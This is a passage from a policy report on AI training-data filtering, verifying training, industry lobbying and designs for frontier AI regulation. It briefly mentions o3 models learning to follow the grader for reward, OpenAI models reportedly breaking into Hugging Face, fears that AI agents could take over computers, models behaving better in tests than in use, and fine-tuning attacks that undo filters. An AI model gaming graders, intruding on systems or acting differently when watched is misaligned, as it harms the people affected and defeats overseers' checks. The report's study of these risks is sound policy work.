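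Later experiments suggest that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. Their largest model trained without the medical words and phrases was only about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the fraction was about 1/30.

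Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model trained on filtered data would be harder to teach to refuse, since it might not recognize a dangerous question. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, so a developer can use filtering and refusal training together.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically adjusted the weights to make the unwanted medical text less probable, the reverse of normal training. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one.

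These improvements strengthen the case for acting before or during pretraining, but they also support the warning that specific rules quickly become outdated. Within six months of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, researchers had a method that worked far better on medical text than removing whole documents.

### The limits of filtering

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put the summary of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it well. A model with web search could find such papers itself, though the person asking could often run the same search, so the model might add little. One of the other safeguards, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked these answers. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied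 the paper.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still significantly limited, and that using several together makes a system more robust. This supports treating filtering as one of several measures, roughly as the EU's Code of Practice does.

Resistance to tampering also depends on the attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, even though it takes thousands of steps. An attacker would still need a suitable collection of dangerous text and the skill to train a model. These may be the main obstacles, and they hinder a government laboratory less than an amateur.

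Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models that work with proteins instead of language. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a virus. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights on protein data that excluded viruses. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Fine-tuning them on the missing proteins restored their performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

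The average also hid large differences between viruses. When the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, filtering clearly reduced its accuracy only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Accuracy barely changed for the family that includes influenza. A regulator concerned mainly about pandemic flu would conclude that the filter had worked if it looked only at average performance on viral proteins.

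Choosing what to remove is also difficult. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and useful knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so keyword lists can't separate them cleanly. It proposes marking hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them. Data that passes a safety screen can still make a model trained on it behave badly.

Filtering training data mostly affects what a model knows. The o3 versions learned to follow the grader because this earned rewards, and removing papers on nerve agents from the training data would not have changed that. All the published filtering experiments also use models much smaller than those at the frontier, and often a substitute for the dangerous subject, although the trend with model size is encouraging.

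### What developers publish about their filters

Even if filtering works, outsiders need a way to tell whether a developer did it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they judged whether it worked.

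Reflection's account of safety filtering for Beam is a single paragraph. The table compares it with what the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* published.

| What an inspector needs to know | O'Brien and colleagues | Reflection's paragraph on safety filtering |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter targeted | Material related to biological threats | Duplicates, personal data and content unsuitable for work |
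| How it chose what to remove | A keyword list and a classifier, with public code | "Automated filtering" |
| How much it removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents in the strict version | No figure |
| How well it worked | Tests against an unfiltered model of the same design | No comparison |

Reflection calls this work "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" and says future filtering will target individual harms. The description is fair, and the company doesn't claim to have removed dangerous biology. The filtering would also satisfy a law that required developers to filter harmful content without specifying which kinds. Beam is an open-weight model, and lasting safeguards matter most for such models.

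Google's report has more than 90 pages, of which about one covers model training. Much of the rest covers risk assessments, tests and safeguards on the finished model. This may be enough for a reader who wants to know how dangerous the model is, but an inspector enforcing a training rule would need far more detail about the training. At a minimum, the developer would have to supply the filter and its cutoff, a sample of the data it kept and removed, and evidence that the released model was trained only on the filtered data.

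### Proof of training data

That last item is the hardest to supply, because a developer could filter one copy of its data, show it to the inspector and train on another. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to catch this, called proof of training data.

Before training, the developer gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of its data and code, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the files. The developer also commits to the random numbers that will set the order of the data. During training, it saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. Afterwards, the inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the resulting weights match those in the second copy. Different data would normally have produced different weights. A model is also slightly better at predicting text it has just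 seen, which helps the inspector check whether the developer used the declared data in a given interval.

The amount of computing an inspector needs depends on how reliably the inspector wants to catch cheating. Suppose a developer divides its training run into 1,000 intervals and secretly uses unfiltered data in 10 of them. Repeating 10 random intervals takes 1% of the original computing but has only about a 10% chance of including one of the bad ones. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to repeat about 260 intervals, or 26% of the run.

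| | Start-up with a $5 million training run | Laboratory with a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 1% of the run | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Repeating 26% of the run | $1.3 million | $260 million |
| Two engineers at $400,000 each | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Engineers as a share of the training cost | 16% | 0.08% |

Staffing is a bigger problem than computing for a small developer, because someone has to make the training repeatable, look after the saved copies and deal with the inspector. A government could pay for the inspection, but the developer would still have to prepare for it.

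The method is also limited technically because chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences between the weights, and a careful cheat could exploit that allowance. Reflection notes that PyTorch, the software it used to train Beam, can produce different random numbers from the same starting value on different generations of hardware.

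Reinforcement learning is even harder to repeat, because the model produces much of its own training material. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks, on about 10,500 chips. The chips did not all wait for one another, so the exact sequence depended partly on which finished first. An inspector could examine the recorded attempts but would struggle to recreate them.

A perfect proof would still establish only that the developer carried out the step. Google's accidental penalty would have passed.

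For filtering, an inspector could instead test the result with the same attack that researchers use, fine-tuning the finished model on the material that should be missing and measuring how quickly it learns. If the developer had only trained the model to hide the knowledge, the knowledge would probably return within a few hundred steps, whereas a well-filtered model might take thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50 in computing. Testing larger models would cost more, and the inspector would need a comparison model, secure storage for the dangerous text and, for a closed model, the developer's permission to fine-tune it. The developer would not have to hand over its training data or make its training repeatable.

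## Interviews, lobbying records and public comments on AI rules

Legislators deciding how strictly to word a training rule rely partly on advice from the companies it would bind. Researchers have looked for the companies' influence in interviews, news articles and public comments. The companies' testimony, letters and donations are also on record.

### What policy experts said in interviews

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who worked on AI policy. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

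Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten experts named influence over academic research, and nine named the selective release of information. Only four thought donations and gifts were already important, though another expected them to become so.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself in 2023, was one example of agenda-setting. Experts worried that such voluntary documents would set the terms for regulation. Three American states have since passed laws that require large developers to write similar documents. The worry was therefore reasonable, although copying a good industry practice would not be capture.

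A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than legislators do. Mandated training steps consist largely of such details. A legislator would depend on the laboratories' figures much more when debating where to set a filter's cutoff than when debating what a finished model may do.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had no market position to defend. Some developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so that reason no longer applies. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs", which is still true at the frontier. The third, the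 former staffer, suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also caution against calling it captured while legislators are still debating the rules.

Seventeen experts can identify methods of influence that a researcher might miss, and staff who sat in the meetings know things that no public record contains. But the counts do not measure how often companies use each method or how well it works. The list may also have prompted some answers, and a sample with more company lobbyists might have given different answers.

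Lobbying records cover more people than interviews do. Wei and colleagues cite a finding by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered were with industry. These figures show who had access, but they don't distinguish companies that asked for stricter rules from those that asked for exemptions.

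### Looking for capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue the methods more systematically. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

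They found 249 instances. Every article had at least one, except for 11 of the Reuters reports. Outside public messaging, the most common category was what they call "elusion of law", such as ignoring or misreading copyright and privacy rules.

How the researchers chose the articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in about 10 of the 25 articles from the forum (40%) but only about 2 of the 75 Reuters reports (3%). The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another team could easily have arrived at a total far from 249.

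Many of the instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Birhane and colleagues count it as a mechanism of capture when a chief executive complains in an interview about unfair rules, even if the complaint influences no legislator. They say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms have. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes further than their data.

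The coders found 49 articles containing a claim that they thought served to justify capture. The most common claim was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest, all of which are arguments for less regulation. These results give little support to the idea that companies mostly ask for heavy rules, though the coders may have been less inclined to label a call for strict safety rules as a justification for capture.

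### What companies tell regulators in public

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite and consider written comments. Critics fear that companies use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check, a tactic known as information capture.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 responses to 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

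Businesses wrote more of these comments than any other group but supported them with less evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. These associations often speak for the same businesses, which may leave the legal argument to them.

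Self-citation was common in every group. Thirty-eight organizations, only 10 of them businesses, accounted for 55% of self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture.

That conclusion is fair within limits, but the number of citations is a poor measure of technical advantage. Suppose a laboratory writes that its own tests found a filter missing 30% of dangerous documents. The comment might cite nothing, yet contain a fact that no university could supply or check. Under this method, it would count as having little evidence.

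The study also doesn't measure what officials did with the comments. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on American rulemaking in general, which found that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time they had changed nothing in the binding text. If companies get more from private meetings than from public comments, they also have little reason to put their best arguments in their comments.

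### From licences in 2023 to opposition in 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not burden small companies building less capable models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, endorsed licensing the same month.

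Critics immediately called this a bid to shut out competitors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, compared such executives to the bootleggers in Yandle's theory. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation. Both worked for companies that stood to lose from licensing, and Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests.

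*Time* magazine reported in June 2023, from documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act by keeping general-purpose systems out of its high-risk category. Wei and colleagues cite this report among their evidence that companies often support regulation in public and resist it in private. OpenAI could have believed both that a licence suited the most capable models and that the high-risk category was a bad fit for a general tool. But the European request concerned a bill close to becoming law, while the American licence was only an idea.

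In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so almost every start-up was exempt. A large company that wanted to burden its rivals might still have liked the bill, because it would have applied to any newcomer that reached the frontier.

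OpenAI, Google, Meta and start-up investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, because developers cannot control what others do with them. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

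Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it regulated models by their size and cost even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The companies' intent and action are clear from their letters. A critic who calls the veto corrosive capture would also have to show that the bill served the public interest and that lobbying, rather than Newsom's stated reason, made an appreciable difference.

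### Pre-emption and election money

The next campaign was for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Two months later Altman, nearly reversing his 2023 testimony, told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

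In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban as too blunt but favoured a national transparency standard. The Senate removed the ban in July, 99 to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't itself repeal a state law.

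The companies' main argument for pre-emption is that 50 different sets of rules are costly to follow. This is true, especially for small firms with few lawyers. A company that wanted regulation to hold back its rivals might prefer to keep the differing state rules. Large companies' support for pre-emption is therefore easier to explain as an attempt to avoid rules, particularly when they propose no binding national standard to replace the state ones.

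In August 2025, a political group called Leading the Future launched with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and a personal contribution from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups, and the *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

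By those figures, the side that wanted lighter rules had about $190 million, more than nine times the $20 million on Anthropic's side. The comparison is rough because these were early sums and pledges, the totals by the November 2026 elections were probably higher, and Public First Action had other donors. Spending is also only evidence of intent, since a donor can back a losing candidate or one who would have voted the same way without the money.

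Still, the split is hard to explain if "the AI industry" is treated as a single interest. Anthropic spent money supporting rules that would apply to it. Its critics answer that it already does much of what those rules require, as the former staffer's theory would predict.

### Amodei's essay and the antitrust waiver

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went further and called for the leading companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second is that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

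The plan has three parts:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
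- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second part raises a legal problem because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly closely resembles one. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had already backed a bill that would narrowly exempt laboratories that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That exemption is easier to defend than one that covers the pace of development, because sharing a warning about a cyberattack doesn't restrict anyone's products.

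Altman replied on September 14 that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged harm is to paying subscribers. Stan notes that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely on the public statements and cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They still have to prove an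 agreement, since several companies could independently decide to slow down after the same alarming incident.

Amodei's critics doubted that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary for his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties, which an evaluator invited in by a company cannot do.

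In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". They do not oppose all talks between the companies, and suggest a structure for such talks until the government takes charge.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters and critics can both cite that phrase. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so even a sincere one needs the others to join. But a general slowdown also protects whoever is ahead. If a rival is six months behind the leader and every company halves its rate of progress, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's present level. A rival that stayed out of the agreement would still need only six months, which gives the leader a reason to ask governments to bind everyone.

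### A standards body without the government

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the model was the regulator of American brokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a private organization that can fine them or expel them from the industry.

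*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as it stood in late September. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its standards.

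The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, the model for the AI body, and approves its rules, and federal law requires most brokers to join. The AI body would have neither government supervision nor mandatory membership, so its members could weaken a standard that became expensive, and a company that disliked the standards could stay outside.

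Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the proposed standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Meta might have had to follow standards drafted by three competitors, so it may have opposed the body because it feared exclusion, disliked regulation, or both. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, has also argued against regulation. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt. Slower training could also reduce Nvidia's sales.

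Mills also reports critics' view that the proposals are partly meant to entrench the leading companies against smaller rivals, and mentions Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, in the same debate. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, could be at a disadvantage even if membership were voluntary. If banks and hospitals began to buy only models that a certified auditor had approved, Cohere would have to meet standards its largest competitors had written and pay an auditor their organization had certified.

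Other critics worry more about weakness than about exclusion. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized it.

According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In November, Amodei returned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI laws and lists the steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken towards them. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. That is a practical argument for starting with a private body, but it does not explain how a public one would later take over.

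### Excluding rivals or avoiding rules

The record supports the suspicion that the large companies seek rules that smaller or slower rivals can't meet. It also supports the suspicion that they try to avoid binding rules, sometimes by offering milder ones.

| Action | As an attempt to exclude rivals | As an attempt to avoid binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft call for licences (2023) | Good fit | Poor fit, unless they expected no law to follow |
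| OpenAI lobbies to ease the EU AI Act (2023) | Poor fit | Good fit |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 (2024) | Poor fit | Good fit |
| OpenAI asks for relief from state laws (2025) | Poor fit, since small firms would save most | Good fit |
| Anthropic funds supporters of AI safeguards (2026) | Possible, if it already complies | Poor fit |
| Amodei asks for an antitrust waiver (2026) | Good fit | Partial fit, since it would relax an existing law |
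| Three companies seek a standards body under federal oversight (2026) | Good fit | Poor fit |
| The same companies plan one without oversight (2026) | Good fit, if customers demand certification | Good fit, if it takes the place of a law |

A desire to avoid regulation explains the large AI companies' lobbying from 2023 to 2025 better than a desire for strict rules does. When a bill was close to passing, most of these companies worked to weaken or stop it, and they spent far more doing so than anyone is known to have spent on getting strict rules passed. They supported licences at times when no bill would have imposed one. This agrees with what most of the experts told Wei and colleagues, and with Moss and Carpenter's view that industry now usually pushes for less regulation.

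The companies may still have fought rules that would have helped them against rivals, as drug makers once did, but it is hard to accuse a company of seeking a rule for that advantage when it fought the rule.

The evidence from 2026 fits the exclusion theory better, especially for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They lead the field, have more to protect than in 2023, and planned to write standards for an industry that includes their competitors. A private authority could both make it harder for newcomers to win customers and persuade legislators that no law is needed.

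Sincere concern would explain much of the same behaviour, since a company that believed its own warnings would also ask for testing, common standards and a slower pace, and would want them to bind its rivals. How it acts when a rule hurts its interests would be better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's offer to let evaluators inspect its training will be more convincing if it keeps them after they report something embarrassing, and its case for legislation will be more credible if it supports penalties that would hurt a company of its size.

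The American proposals cover licences, testing, audits, incident reports and the pace of development, and none would require a particular training method. The fear that leading American laboratories will write their own training methods into law is therefore still a prediction. Chinese developers did help to draft a standard that includes training steps, but we would need the earlier drafts and a record of each company's requests to show that they shaped it in their favour.

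## Rule designs meant to limit capture and paper compliance

Legislators can reduce what companies gain from lobbying and filing empty paperwork, though they can't stop either. The main choices are whom a rule covers, what it requires and who checks compliance. Most of the designs proposed so far address only capture or only paper compliance, and companies could use any of them to their own advantage.

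### Covering companies instead of models

A coverage threshold exempts small developers, which answers the objection that the rule favors incumbents, but it does not address paper compliance. Most proposals have set the threshold by the computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that such thresholds go out of date. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 operations that would have triggered California's SB 1047. Computation is also hard to count. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, or if another model generated some of the training text, lawmakers have to decide whether the extra computation counts.

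They would regulate companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the past year, or plans to this year. Legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods, and start-ups stay exempt. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one. Such a split would also be easy to spot, since there are five to ten American companies at the frontier.

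There is another reason to apply a data-filtering rule to whole companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most powerful model lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, but who also owns a much weaker model that has it. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule that covered only the largest models would not require the developer to filter the weaker model's training data.

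They worry more about the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. This matters a great deal for biology, because an open-weight model from a small company could do as much harm as one from a large company. Exempting small developers protects competition but leaves some dangerous models outside the rule.

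Spending thresholds also become outdated. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and a company whose spending grew that fast would go from $200 million to more than $1 billion in two years. Companies would also lobby over the number, since a leading laboratory gains from a threshold just low enough to cover its nearest rival. A spending test covers a well-funded newcomer that has no customers yet, which California's revenue test exempts.

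### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues applied their advice to nine safety practices, including filtering and auditing training data. In 2024 they judged that duties to filter and audit data should stay abstract for the time being. Researchers did not yet understand the full range of risks in a dataset, so a very specific duty might be useless or even harmful. But they thought rules on what developers report to governments could already be specific, partly because companies have reasons to withhold information.

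A rule that sets out a principle instead of a required training step can limit paper compliance. If the law prohibits models from containing dangerous biological knowledge, a developer can't defend a useless filter by proving that it ran. But officials have to know that the filter was useless. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might even place staff permanently in developers' offices. Those officials would learn a lot, but daily contact would also give the developer more opportunity to capture them.

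Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if good safety measures exist and policymakers can describe them, if people outside the frontier companies can improve those measures about as well as people inside, and if legal certainty is a main aim. They thought AI did not meet these conditions in 2024. Biology filters now come much closer, because experiments have shown that filters using little compute can keep most of the targeted knowledge out of a model, and researchers outside the largest laboratories did much of that work. Human feedback is further from meeting the conditions, since a developer can complete the training without knowing what the model learned from it.

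A regulator could therefore write a specific rule for biology filters now and leave other training methods to principles. Starting with rules has a precedent in American nuclear regulation, which began with concrete requirements written by in-house experts and moved towards principles later.

### Testing the finished model

A performance test addresses the paper-compliance objection most directly, because a developer that only carried out a pointless step would fail the test. It also helps a newcomer with a cheaper method, who only has to show that the method works.

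Testing well for a rare failure takes many attempts, and someone who knows the subject has to judge the answers. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and less well in actual use. They add that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators, for example, ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

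Filtering is less exposed to this problem than most training steps, because an inspector can measure how fast the model relearns the missing material instead of trusting its answers. This test requires access to the weights, or at least the developer's help. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that someone who tests a model through the company's online service can't easily tell whether the company changed the model afterwards.

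Companies could capture a performance rule by influencing the pass mark and the choice of questions, since they know best which questions their models fail. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but outsiders then can't see if the test is too easy.

### Approval before release

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The regulator's power to refuse makes it harder for a firm to satisfy the rule with empty paperwork. A drug company also has reason to behave well because it will need the same regulator's approval for its next drug.

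Drug approval works because regulators can identify the product and the firm, measure the main risks, and see whether a company is running trials. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Fine-tuning can make an approved model behave very differently, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect, though they say there is no proof, that approval depends partly on an industry having few firms. If so, approval works best in the concentrated market that critics fear it would create.

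Approval is also a weak way to enforce promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 commitments. An AI regulator that approved a model in return for a promise of better filtering next time might also wait years for the company to keep it.

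Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. Before a large training run, the developer would need authorization covering the model's design, expected abilities and safety measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. For a biology filter, the useful stage is the one before training, when correcting the filter costs little. Correcting it afterwards could mean repeating a $1 billion run.

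Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and notes that only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died on the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because foreign airlines were flying the planes. The report itself lists serious obstacles, such as developers using unapproved models internally and the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements.

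Delay is the main threat to newcomers, and a deadline for the regulator can limit it. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug. *Certified Safe* describes how Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. But if a missed deadline counts as approval, a large company could get approved by sending a small agency more documents than it can review in time.

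### Competing private regulators

Hadfield proposes that the government set a required result and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every covered developer would have to hire one. She developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. In biology, the government might require that a model make it no easier for anyone other than a government to build a biological weapon than it is without AI. One regulator might then insist on filtering while another accepted a different safeguard, and both would invest in better tests to attract clients. This design mainly addresses the worry that the law will require one company's method indefinitely.

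Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence and all its business, and that rival regulators have a reason to report it. She thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public officials, and perhaps less likely. Her argument is plausible where failures are frequent and visible, as with self-driving car accidents, but a regulator with a poor test for biological weapons could keep its licence for decades because no attack happened to occur.

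Ball had earlier proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a private regulator's licence, every developer certified by that regulator would lose this protection. A careful company would avoid a lax regulator because another client's disaster could end the company's own protection.

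Ball calls this a blunt instrument, which could make it less effective. If three of the five leading laboratories used the same regulator, officials might hesitate to strip all three of protection at once, and the laboratories would know this. Ball also suggests making the regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of such people on the staff.

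How the government pays private regulators also affects how carefully they inspect. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which developers see how carefully a regulator inspects before deciding how safe to be. Suppose that careful inspection costs a regulator $1 million more than a token effort, and that the government pays a bounty of $3 million for each unsafe developer caught. Developers with a careful regulator behave safely, so that regulator earns no bounty and ends up $1 million worse off than a careless one, which also catches nobody.

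Now suppose the government pays the $3 million unless the regulator misses something it should have found. The careful regulator earns $2 million, while the careless one loses its payment once officials discover what it missed. Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators this way supports careful ones and deters unsafe work, but can also slow developers when the risks are low. This result comes from a model, not a real market, and the payment scheme requires a government that can discover what regulators miss.

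California's governor approved a law on independent verification organizations on September 9, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The framework is voluntary, and the organizations must have appropriate expertise, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further. DLA Piper writes that it would require the federal government to license and oversee such organizations, which large developers would then hire for audits.

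### Auditors chosen by lot

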